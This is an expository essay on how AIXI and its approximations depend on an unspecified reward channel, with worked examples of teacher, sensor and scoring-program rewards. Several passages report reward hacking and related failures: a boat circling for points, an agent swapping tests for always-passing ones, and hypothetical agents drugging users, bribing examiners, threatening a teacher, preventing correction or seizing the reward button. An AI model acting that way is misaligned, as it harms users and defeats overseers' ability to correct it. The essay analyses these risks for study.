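# Specifying the reward channel when building AIXI or its approximations

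## AIXI and the place of reward in its definition

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in March 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as a formal solution to the problem of an agent whose goal and environment are unknown in advance. AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximize the total. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a limiting case. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

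The reward signal is the number the agent receives at each step. In any real machine, something has to measure whatever that number depends on, produce the number, encode it and deliver it to the agent. This whole path is the reward channel, and the person, sensor or program at its start is the reward source. Hutter's definition specifies exactly what the agent does with the signal but does not specify the channel. The omission is easy to miss because the formula includes a symbol for reward.

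### Percepts, programs and weights

The agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, made up of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. Rewards can be very sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other time.

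Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Two tapes connect them. The agent writes its action on one, and the environment reads it and writes the next percept on the other. The percept contains both the reward and an observation, such as a camera image. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Hutter marks off part of the input as reward because humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to tell it what is good and bad, not the other way round.

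The agent does not know which environment it faces, so AIXI keeps every computable possibility open. An environment hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts, rewards included. AIXI's belief is the universal mixture: all such programs at once, with a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long. Each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff had already weighted programs this way in the 1960s, for predicting sequences that the predictor cannot influence, and Hutter's step was to let the programs respond to actions. Given actions $a_1 \dots a_k$, the mixture assigns to the percepts $x_1 \dots x_k$ the probability

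$$\xi(x_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k}) = x_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Learning is elimination. Once a program prints a percept that differs from the one the agent received, in the observation or in the reward, it drops out of the sum. The survivors keep their relative weights. Noisy environments need no special treatment, since a noisy environment is itself a mixture of deterministic ones. (The probabilities add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing; the shortfall goes by the name of semimeasure loss.)

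To choose an action, the agent also has to score possible futures. Hutter scores a future by the sum of its rewards, $r_k + \dots + r_m$, where $m$ is the last cycle of a finite lifetime. A policy is a rule that turns histories into actions, and its value is the expected sum of future rewards from following it. The number of cycles the agent sums over is its horizon, and a short horizon can lead to poor choices. Hutter points out that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess, even if the designers refined the reward by counting the pieces on the board.

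An agent with no last cycle needs a discount instead, a set of weights that shrink as rewards recede into the future. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, writes the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

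Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the reward at step $k$, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward. If $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$ and the agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 ten steps later, the later reward counts for $3 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1.05$, so the agent waits. With 0.8 in place of 0.9, the later reward counts for about 0.32, so the agent takes the 1, even though the reward signal and the agent's beliefs are the same.

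The theory does not determine the right discount. Genewein and colleagues say that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution for tasks of no fixed length. In 2003 Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He could leave out the reward channel because the formula takes reward as a given part of the agent's input.

### The formula, term by term

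In its simplest version, with a finite lifetime $m$, AIXI chooses in cycle $k$ the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\;\bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The last sum is over every program $q$ that prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1 \dots o_mr_m$ when $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$. That string contains the percepts the agent has already received and one imagined continuation, so the sum measures how plausible the continuation is. The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect if that continuation occurred.

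The operators further left do the planning. Each $\sum_{o r}$ averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each $\max$ picks the best action for its cycle. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. The $\arg\max$ on the far left returns the first action of the best plan. The agent performs it, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

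The only goal in AIXI's formula is a large sum of rewards. The symbol $r$ appears in the bracket, where the agent adds rewards together, and in the condition on $q$, where rewards are part of the output a program must print correctly. (The averaging signs only range over the possible values of $r$.) The formula has no term for chess or human welfare, and no function that turns camera images into scores. If checkmate leads to a reward in the agent's world, $q$ encodes that fact along with the physics of the board, and the agent has to infer it from the numbers it receives.

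Genewein and colleagues make the same point by dividing an environment into its dynamics (how the state changes and what the agent perceives of it) and its reward function. The agent knows neither, and each reward gives it only partial information about the task. The division is meant to help the reader, and a program in the mixture need not have a separate part for rewards.

### Two programs and two actions

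Suppose the mixture contains only two programs and the agent is in its first cycle. Program P is 10 bits long and program Q is 12, so their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can press a left lever or a right lever. Both programs predict a green light after left and a red light after right, and their predictions differ only in the reward.

| Program | Relative weight | After left | After right |
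|---|---|---|---|
| P (10 bits) | 0.8 | green light, reward 1 | red light, reward 0 |
| Q (12 bits) | 0.2 | green light, reward 0 | red light, reward 1 |

If the agent acts for only one cycle, pressing left has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ and pressing right has 0.2, so AIXI presses left. With two cycles, the agent learns from the first reward which program is true, so it can get a reward of 1 in the second cycle whatever it pressed in the first. The expected totals are then 1.8 for left and 1.2 for right, so AIXI still presses left.

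Suppose the lights and program lengths stay the same but the rewards are swapped, so that P rewards right and Q rewards left. With one cycle to go, the expected reward is 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right, so AIXI presses right. The levers and lights look the same in both set-ups, and the agent has the same formula and weights, but it presses the opposite lever because the rewards differ.

The size of the rewards also affects the action. If Q in the original table gave a reward of 5 for right instead of 1, right would be worth $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$ against 0.8 for left, and AIXI would choose right even though Q is the less plausible program. The choice of $U$ can change the action too. A different universal machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists often treat as harmless in the long run. But if it made P 13 bits long and Q 11, their weights would swap,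 and the first action would change under the original rewards. Genewein and colleagues concede that this may be more than a theoretical nuisance in practice.

What the agent learns from its first press is also instructive. Say it presses left in the original set-up and receives a green light and a reward of 1. Both programs predicted the green light, so the light tells it nothing, and it is the reward that eliminates Q. Had the reward channel delivered a 0 by mistake, the agent would have eliminated P, the true program, and it would have had no grounds for suspecting anything. (The full mixture also contains programs in which rewards are sometimes wrong, so AIXI proper could recover, but it would need further percepts to do so.)

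An agent can learn only so much even from a perfect reward signal. Hutter shows that the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true environment along the history that the agent actually produces. To act optimally, the agent also needs good predictions for the actions it did not take, and this convergence does not guarantee them. His HeavenHell example is the extreme case, with two environments whose rewards are opposite. In one, a first action of 1 brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, and a first action of 0 brings no reward in any cycle. In the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that does not know beforehand which environment it is in must choose its first action before it sees any evidence, and in one of the two environments it loses all $m$ rewards by that choice.

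### Reward signal, intended task and utility function

Suppose a designer wants an agent to win chess games by legal moves. That is the intended task, and the reward signal is the series of numbers the agent receives while it plays. Catt describes the usual way to connect the two, which is to give a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss, so that an agent that maximises expected reward has to learn to play well. This works as long as the rewards match the results. If a bug in the scoring program also gives the same reward as a win when the opponent's clock breaks, the intended task hasn't changed, but AIXI will value a broken clock exactly as much as a checkmate, because its formula has no term that would mark the reward as an error.

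A utility function, by contrast, is a rule fixed by the designers that scores whole histories or states of the world. It need not use a reward signal at all. For example, a chess program that reads its own record of moves and scores 1 for every checkmate has a utility function in this sense. It does not have to learn what counts as success or receive a number from outside. The term can be confusing because Hutter uses "utility" for the sum of future rewards. His usage is formally valid, since adding up the $r$'s in a history is one way of scoring it, but this utility function is unusual because all its content comes from whatever writes the $r$'s.

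### Every environment on paper, one mechanism in the machine

The theorems about AIXI don't help with the choice of mechanism because they are so general. Hutter states that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Catt counts Pareto optimality among the criteria too weak to be useful. Genewein and colleagues report a more informative result, that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the weights given above.

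Both theorems range over environments, which the theory defines as producing rewards, so Hutter never has to specify how the rewards come about. A teacher, a thermometer and a short circuit that always reads 1 are all in the class, provided they are computable, and the theorems hold for each of them. They guarantee a high reward under whatever mechanism is in place, but not that the intended task gets done.

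In 2012 Hutter wrote that once one fixes finite sets of actions and percepts, a reasonable $U$ and a large finite lifetime, AIXI's actions are completely and uniquely defined. Catt, his student, calls the reward space (the set of possible rewards) a free variable, an "unspecified implementation detail". Both are right, because the formula is complete as a function from histories to actions but doesn't specify the apparatus that generates the histories. The original claim to have solved the problem of the unknown goal needs the same qualification, because AIXI can cope with not knowing the goal, but the designers still have to supply a signal that expresses it.

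AIXI is incomputable, so programs that approximate it replace the universal mixture with a smaller class of models and the exhaustive planning with a search through sampled futures. These programs still add up rewards, so something must supply the rewards.

Hutter himself has to specify the reward when he imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO. He suggests combining the robot's own "well-being", for example its battery level and the condition of its parts, with reward and punishment from teachers. Following this suggestion commits a builder to four choices.

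The builder must choose the sources of reward, here a battery gauge and a human teacher, and decide how much weight to give each. The builder must also decide how to convert a battery percentage and a teacher's frown into a single number, and whether the agent receives that number in every cycle or only at the end of a lesson. The signal travels through physical parts, such as a wire or a microphone and then a memory cell, and a fault or tampering in any of them can change the reward the agent receives.

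The fourth choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. In the formal definition, the two tapes mark this boundary. In the robot, the battery, the gauge, the memory cell that holds $r_k$ and the processor that runs the agent share one casing, which the robot can open with its own hands. Somebody has to decide which of these parts belong to the agent and which to the environment. The formula gives no guidance for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on, because it treats the agent as outside that world.

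## Where the reward comes from: teachers, body sensors and scoring programs

The reward signal can come from a person who presses a button, a sensor that measures the agent's condition, or a program that scores what has happened. Hutter's robot has a teacher and sensors on its body, while a chess computer can use a program alone. Each source can respond only to the information it receives, and AIXI learns to produce whatever the source rewards.

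### A teacher with a button

A human teacher can supply the reward by pressing a button wired to the agent's input when the agent does well, so nobody has to define the intended task in code. A teacher who wants a tidy room looks at the room and presses the button if it is tidy. She can change her mind about what counts as tidy without anyone reprogramming the robot.

Hutter expects AIXI to learn even from crude teachers, as long as their rewards favour good actions on average. Suppose a teacher presses the reward button after 70% of good actions and, through inattention, after 40% of bad ones. If each press gives a reward of 1, good actions earn 0.7 on average and bad ones earn 0.4, so an agent that maximises expected reward will come to prefer good actions.

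Mistakes that favour one particular action do more harm. Say the robot can put the clothes away in ten minutes or push them under the bed in one. The two rooms look the same from the doorway and the teacher presses the button for both, so pushing the clothes under the bed earns the same reward in a tenth of the time. The button pays for rooms that look tidy to her when she looks, and it departs from the intended task wherever looking is not enough. (Hutter also lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things a reward maximiser might do.)

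Teaching also takes time. Because AIXI has everything to learn, Hutter thinks a robot controlled by it would need an early "childhood" with suitable training sequences and reward shaping, meaning extra rewards for steps towards a goal.

### Gauges on the agent's own body

To reward a robot for its physical condition, a builder needs a voltmeter on the battery, sensors for heat or wear in the joints, and a rule that turns their readings into a number. These sensors work in every cycle and need no human. But they measure only the robot's own body, so their readings don't show whether it has done its errands. A robot with no other source of reward does best by staying on its charger, which keeps the battery full and spares the joints.

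In 2003, Hutter considered what would happen without rewards from body sensors. A robot rewarded only for its work has some reason to look after itself, because a faulty robot works badly and gets less reward. But it may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, which leaves too little time to learn that it should have recharged. Until then, programs in which the charge matters and programs in which it doesn't can predict the same rewards, so the robot can't tell from experience which are right. If the reward is proportional to the charge, every drop in charge lowers the reward, and the robot can learn to recharge without ever running its battery flat.

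Hutter compares this with animals, which survive through reflexes, innate behaviour, an internal reward tied to the condition of their organs, and a protected childhood. He thinks robot builders can choose from the same solutions, but that an autonomous robot can't start from scratch.

### A program that keeps score

A scoring program computes the reward from a record of events. For chess, it needs only the moves and the rules, because the rules define a win entirely by what happens on the board. It applies the same test every time and can score millions of games. Few tasks can be judged so completely from a record. To score how tidy a room is, the program needs a camera and code that grades images, and it will then reward images that get a high grade, whether or not the room is tidy.

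*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes two cases in which a scoring program works as written but rewards behavior its programmers didn't want. In the first, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by driving in circles with its boat on fire instead of following the course. In the second, a program rewards an agent for code that passes a set of tests, and the agent can get the reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Programmers usually respond to such failures by stopping the agent, changing the scoring rule (for instance, by adding waypoints to the race course) and training again. Byrnes agrees that this works well for now.

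A teacher judges the agent's behaviour as it happens, so she can withhold reward for a new trick if she notices it. Whoever writes a scoring program has to foresee the trick, because the program will reward it until someone rewrites the rule.

### How the weights change what the robot does

Hutter's robot combines two of these sources, and a small program has to add them up. Hutter gives no weights. For illustration, suppose the builder scales the battery level $b$, the bodily condition $c$ and the teacher's reward $t$ from 0 to 1 and pays

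$$r_k = w_b\,b_k + w_c\,c_k + w_t\,t_k, \qquad w_b + w_c + w_t = 1$$

The battery is at 20% when the teacher asks the robot to carry a heavy box upstairs. The errand takes ten cycles and uses up the remaining charge. Charging to full also takes ten cycles. The teacher gives a reward of 1 in every cycle the robot spends on the errand and 0 in every other cycle. Carrying the box wears the joints a little. The averages over the ten cycles are as follows.

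| | Battery | Condition | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Carry the box | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Assume that the robot has already learned to predict these figures and looks ten cycles ahead. Its choice then depends on the weights.

| Weights (battery, condition, teacher) | Reward per cycle, charging | Reward per cycle, carrying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | charge |
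| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.62 | carry |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.76 | carry |

The robot obeys whenever $w_t$ is greater than $0.5\,w_b + 0.1\,w_c$. The teacher has a weight of 0.2 in both the first and last rows, but the robot disobeys her in one and obeys her in the other. A builder who moved weight from the battery to the joints would unintentionally change how the robot treats its teacher.

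A source's nominal weight can also be a poor guide to its influence on behavior. If the teacher in the middle row gives reward only in the cycle when the box arrives, her average reward falls from 1 to 0.1. Carrying is then worth 0.26 per cycle and charging 0.44, so the robot stays on its charger.

With the middle weights and a ten-cycle horizon, the robot obeys and ends up at the top of the stairs with a flat battery. If it looks twenty cycles ahead instead, and a stopped robot's reward counts as zero, carrying the box first brings a total of 6.2. Charging first brings 13.8 if the teacher is willing to wait for her box and 10.4 if she withdraws the request, so the robot charges. But with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and a teacher who will not wait, carrying first brings 8.1 and charging first brings 5.2, so the robot carries the box even though it predicts that it will then stop for good.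 The builder has to decide which of these behaviours is intended.

The robot receives only the sum, so if its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5, it cannot tell from that number whether the battery, a joint or the teacher was responsible. The builder can include the gauge readings in the observation. This does not change the reward, and it lets the robot work out which part has changed.

### How little the reward has to teach

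In his original 2000 paper, Hutter argued more generally that an agent can learn mostly from its observations. His example is a relation $R$ between objects and their properties, such as the size, colour and shape of 18 geometrical figures. In some cycles the teacher shows the agent an object with one of its properties. In others she shows only the object and asks for a property. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the object and its answer are a pair in $R$, and 0 if they aren't.

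A short program that predicts a long run of complete pairs has to contain $R$ in some form, because $R$ is the regularity that makes them predictable. AIXI favours short programs that fit its percepts, so it learns $R$ from the pairs whether or not it receives any rewards. It still has to learn to look up the object and give an answer that fits $R$, but this takes only a small addition to the program, and the size of that addition doesn't grow with the complexity of $R$. The rewards therefore have to carry only a constant number of bits, $O(1)$.

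Without the complete pairs, the agent receives only questions and rewards. The observations then no longer contain $R$, so the rewards have to supply all $K(R)$ bits of it, where $K(R)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $R$. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per cycle, and much less at the start, when nearly all the answers are wrong.

Suppose $R$ takes 1,000 bits to describe and each question has 16 equally likely answers, one of them right. A complete pair supplies four bits, so about 250 pairs are enough. An agent that guesses gets a reward of 1 in one cycle out of 16 on average. Each cycle's reward then carries about 0.34 bits on average, so the agent needs about 3,000 cycles.

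Hutter applies the argument to chess. An agent rewarded only for winning could learn the game in principle, but he considers the learning unacceptably slow in practice. He suggests first showing it sensible games as pairs of positions and moves, then asking it for moves and grading them. In 2012 he still said that a pure reward maximiser would listen to a teacher and learn in this way.

He offers the argument as motivation rather than as a proof, and it assumes that the teacher never shows a wrong example. The reward still matters, because even if the channel carries only a few bits, they determine how the agent uses everything else it knows. An instruction to give answers outside $R$ is about as short as an instruction to give answers inside it. If someone wired the button backwards, the agent would learn $R$ from the examples just as quickly and then use it to give wrong answers.

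The same paper describes a case in which those few bits are missing. An agent has $T$ cycles to find the lowest value of a function and sees the value of each point it tries. The only nonzero reward comes in the last cycle and depends on the last value. AIXI cannot learn from the values it sees, because it has no information that low values are good. If it faces $N$ such problems one after another, it gets $N$ informative rewards and has time to discover how reward depends on the function's value.

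### Whether a sum of rewards can express every goal

Besides the problem of finding a source that rewards the right things, there is the question of whether any reward signal can express the builder's goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

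They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories or, when chance is involved, between lotteries over histories. Four of their five axioms are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of lotteries. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that anyone who prefers $A$ to $B$ also prefers a coin flip between $A$ and $C$ to the same coin flip between $B$ and $C$. Continuity requires that if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

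Preferences that satisfy these four have a utility function $u$ over histories, and there is an easy way to turn it into rewards: at each step, pay the amount by which that step raised $u$. The catch is that the reward source may then have to remember the whole history. The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes this burden. Take any two histories and put the same step $t$, one observation and one action, in front of both. The preference between them must keep its direction, and its strength must change by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on $t$. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form

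$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, $h$. The reward now depends only on the latest observation and action, which makes it a Markov reward. The preferences also determine the discount, so the designers can no longer choose one for convenience.

Some ordinary goals fail the test. Suppose the builder of Hutter's robot wants as much approval from the teacher as possible, provided the expected energy balance does not fall below zero. Plan A brings an approval of 1 and a balance of +1, plan B an approval of 3 and a balance of −1, and plan C an approval of 0 and a balance of +1. The builder prefers A to B, because B breaks the condition. But the builder prefers a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C, because both meet the condition and the first has an expected approval of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for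 the second. This reversal violates independence, so no choice of weights on battery and teacher can express the goal. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with an example of a constrained Markov decision process.

The fifth axiom excludes goals such as "use a different hand each time", in which the value of a step depends on the one before. The builder can often fix this by including the previous step in what the reward source observes. Completeness is harder to work around, because a person may have no preference at all between an act of justice and an act of mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a scalar reward can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values, and urges designers to know what they are giving up when they use one.

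These results fit AIXI imperfectly. In its simplest form, AIXI adds up rewards without discounting them, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that a plain sum is enough only if the preferences also satisfy a stricter additivity axiom. A reward source can get around this by discounting each reward before sending it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) adds that theorems about the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions, which do not apply to AIXI because its environments may depend on the entire past. Bowling and colleagues allow such environments and require only the reward to be Markov. AIXI does not need a Markov reward either, because a program in its mixture can compute rewards from the entire history. The first four axioms might therefore be enough for AIXI in principle,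 if a builder could supply a reward source with a perfect memory.

Bowling and colleagues also cover the case in which the designer has the preferences and the agent only receives the rewards. The designer may observe things that the agent does not, and the theorem then gives rewards as a function of the designer's observations. This proves that suitable rewards exist, but someone still has to build the device that produces them. For example, a designer may prefer histories in which the robot's owner is content. Some reward corresponds to that preference, but a voltage gauge in the robot's casing doesn't measure the owner's contentment.

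### Rewards from measurements of the world

David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that rewards could come from measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and health metrics. A reward of this kind is "grounded", meaning that it comes from the consequences of an action rather than from a human's prior opinion of it. They think even one such signal might be enough to produce broad competence, but not to let users steer the agent.

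To let the user steer the agent, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that computes a single reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and these reports gradually retrain the network. The scheme thus uses all three kinds of source. Sensors take measurements, a program combines them, and a person corrects the program. In terms of Hutter's robot, the teacher no longer rewards the robot directly but adjusts $w_b$, $w_c$ and $w_t$. Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to support a lot of autonomous learning.

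Byrnes thinks the plan would fail, first because the agent could manipulate the measurements. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, an agent can get more reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could raise the hours of sleep by drugging the user, and the exam results by bribing the examiner. Silver had anticipated part of this in a podcast interview. He said that an agent that took account of people's distress would change course as soon as its pursuit of some quantity began to upset them, though he did not claim to have the full answer. Byrnes replies that the agent can also get more reward by forcing people to show fewer signs of distress.

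Byrnes also doubts that retraining the network would help. He imagines a network that chooses among reward functions built from a hundred measurements. If every one of those functions would lead a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, choosing among them cleverly would make no difference. The argument depends on all of them being dangerous, which Byrnes does not prove. He supports the claim with examples and offers to explain how an agent could exploit any reward function that someone writes down.

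Silver's answer works for errors that the user notices while she can still correct them. Byrnes is concerned with an agent that can foresee the correction and prevent it. AIXI is such an agent, at least in theory. Its environment hypotheses predict future rewards, including the effects of any retraining, so it would take the user's corrections into account when choosing its actions. Byrnes also worries that an agent may plan using a learned estimate of reward that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations. This applies more to approximations that use such estimates than to AIXI itself, which plans directly on the rewards it predicts.

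Sutton replied on X and Byrnes answered him there, according to a note Byrnes added to his essay on 25 April 2025. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from June 2025, Byrnes still expected such failures to return as a serious problem, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than in natural language.

In the discussion below the first essay, Byrnes described a reward source that he does expect to work for a while, in which a person presses a button only once they are sure of the result. People tend to press when a plan sounds good and regret it when the plan fails, so they should wait until, for example, the money the agent was supposed to earn is in the bank and has passed an audit. A commenter objected that keeping a human in the loop would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that the human only has to judge the outcome, much as people can tell whether an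 umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

The waiting makes rewards rare, so the method needs an agent that can learn from very few of them. Hutter's argument about chess suggests how slow that can be. The method also doesn't help with work that people cannot judge even afterwards. Byrnes gives the example of AI alignment research, where he thinks the agent would learn to produce arguments that convince the person with the button, whether or not the arguments were correct. He also expects the method to work only until the agent can seize the button.

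## How the reward is encoded and timed

If a teacher waits for an audit before pressing the reward button, the reward arrives weeks after the work it is for. The builder has to decide how many cycles those weeks contain, how many cycles ahead the agent plans, and what number the press sends. Katayama (2019) writes in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* that the inputs a user of AIXI must supply include a finite set of rewards between a lowest and a highest value, and a function that gives, for each cycle, the last cycle the agent plans for.

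Katayama notes that papers on AIXI do not discuss how to represent real numbers, and restricts rewards to rational numbers, which a computer can store exactly. With arbitrary real numbers, the agent can get stuck choosing the best action, because it has to compare values, and a digit-by-digit comparison of two equal numbers with endless digits never finishes.

### Range and resolution

A physical channel carries a fixed number of bits per cycle, and $d$ bits can distinguish at most $2^d$ rewards. If the builder of Hutter's robot sends the battery level in three bits, there are eight levels, each 12.5 percentage points wide. A fall in charge from 74% to 63% stays inside one level, so the reward doesn't change. With seven bits, the levels would be less than one percentage point wide.

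The maximum reward also matters, because an agent gets no extra reward for an outcome better than the best one its channel can represent. For example, if a teacher can send only 0 or 1 and sends 1 for adequate work, the teacher cannot send more for excellent work.

### Cycles, seconds and delays

AIXI's formula measures time in cycles, not seconds. A robot with a ten-cycle horizon looks ten seconds ahead if a cycle lasts one second, and two and a half hours ahead if it lasts fifteen minutes. The discount also applies per cycle. With a discount of 0.9 and one-second cycles, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each second of delay. If the builder shortens the cycle to a tenth of a second without changing the discount, the reward keeps only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ of its weight after one second. Keeping the original rate per second requires a discount of about 0.99.

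The planning horizon has to cover the delay between an action and its reward. Suppose the teacher needs five seconds to look round the room and press the button, and the robot plans four one-second cycles ahead. Her reward for an action then arrives after the end of the plan the robot used to choose that action, so the robot never acts to get it. The builder can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computation, or lengthen the cycle, which makes the robot slower to react.

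AIXI can easily learn that rewards are delayed, because a program that delays every reward by ten cycles is only slightly longer than one that delivers rewards immediately. A constant delay also doesn't change the ranking of plans under a geometric discount with an unlimited horizon, since every reward shrinks by the same factor.

Unequal delays can change the robot's choice even when the weights stay the same. With equal weights of 0.4 on battery and teacher, the robot carried the box (0.62 per cycle) rather than charge (0.44). If the gauges report at once but the teacher's reward arrives ten cycles late, a discount of 0.9 per cycle effectively shrinks her weight from 0.4 to about 0.14. Carrying is then worth only 0.36, so the robot stays on its charger.

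### A reward of one bit

How coarse can a reward signal be before it stops doing its job? Catt studies the extreme case, in which every reward is 0 or 1. The original rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewritten environment uses the probability of a 1 to carry the size of the reward. If $\mu$ is the original environment, $h$ the history and $a$ the latest action, the rewritten environment $\bar\mu$ assigns

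$$\bar\mu(o1\mid ha)=\sum_{r}\mu(or\mid ha)\,r,\qquad \bar\mu(o0\mid ha)=\sum_{r}\mu(or\mid ha)\,(1-r)$$

An environment that used to give a reward of 0.7 now gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is still 0.7. The probabilities of observing $o$ with reward 1 and with reward 0 add up to the probability $\mu$ originally assigned to $o$, so the rewriting leaves the semimeasure loss unchanged.

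Replacing the true rewards with weighted coin flips adds noise. An agent that receives the true rewards can tell an action that always yields 0.7 from one that always yields 0.6 by trying each once. With coin flips, it needs about 180 tries of each before the difference reaches two standard errors.

In some environments the issue goes beyond noise. Catt constructs one in which the first reward determines the probabilities of all later rewards. The possible rewards are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the observation never changes. The last column gives the discounted sum of later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9.

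| First reward | Later rewards | Value after the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 1 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 1 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 | 3.33 |

A fixed one-bit code has to send two of these three first rewards as the same bit. The two histories then look identical to the agent, yet they need different values, and one history cannot have two values. Rewriting the environment differently doesn't help, because the histories have already merged. Catt concludes that no fixed one-bit code preserves values exactly in every history-based environment. (Weighted coin flips are not a fixed code, but they have a similar problem here, since a first reward of 1/2 can arrive as either bit.)

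### When one bit is enough

The counterexample depends on a reward that also carries information about the future, which normally comes from the observation. Catt proves that a one-bit reward suffices when rewards carry no such information, meaning that the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on past actions and observations. The policy must also ignore past rewards. Every such policy then has the same value in the one-bit environment as in the original, and a policy that is optimal for the one-bit rewards is also optimal for the original rewards.

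According to Catt, this covers Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, and versions that depend on a fixed number of past steps. It also covers partially observable Markov processes, in which a hidden state produces the observations. I read this last inclusion narrowly, as holding under the convention that the agent tracks the hidden state through observations and actions alone.

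Without that convention, Catt's own counterexample counts as a partially observable Markov process, with one hidden state for each of the three futures.

The condition that policies ignore past rewards excludes most learners. AIXI, for example, learns from its rewards, so its actions depend on them. Catt concedes that a good policy would naturally look at past rewards, and adds that most reinforcement learning theory assumes otherwise because this makes the analysis easier. The theorem therefore fits an agent that already knows its environment and only has to act well in it.

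### Why Bayesian learning survives

For an agent that is still learning, Catt proves that the mixture over all one-bit environments is dominant, and that rewriting AIXI's whole mixture into one-bit form also produces a dominant mixture. A mixture is dominant over a class of environments if it gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any member of the class gives it. Dominance makes the mixture's predictions converge to the truth.

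The original environment and an encoder placed between it and the agent together form another environment that sends bits. If the encoder is computable, the mixture already contains this combined environment and can learn it like any other.

This is consistent with the counterexample, as running the learner in it shows. Suppose the code sends 0 as 0, and both 1/2 and 1 as 1. An agent whose first bit is 1 then faces a stream with either two thirds 1s or one third 1s. If the two streams are equally likely, the agent expects a 1 half the time and values its future at 5. Twenty bits later, the odds typically favour the correct stream by about 100 to 1, and the agent's predictions are nearly as good as they can be. The agent still learns, but if it had seen the actual first reward, it would have known immediately whether the value was 6.67 or 3.33.

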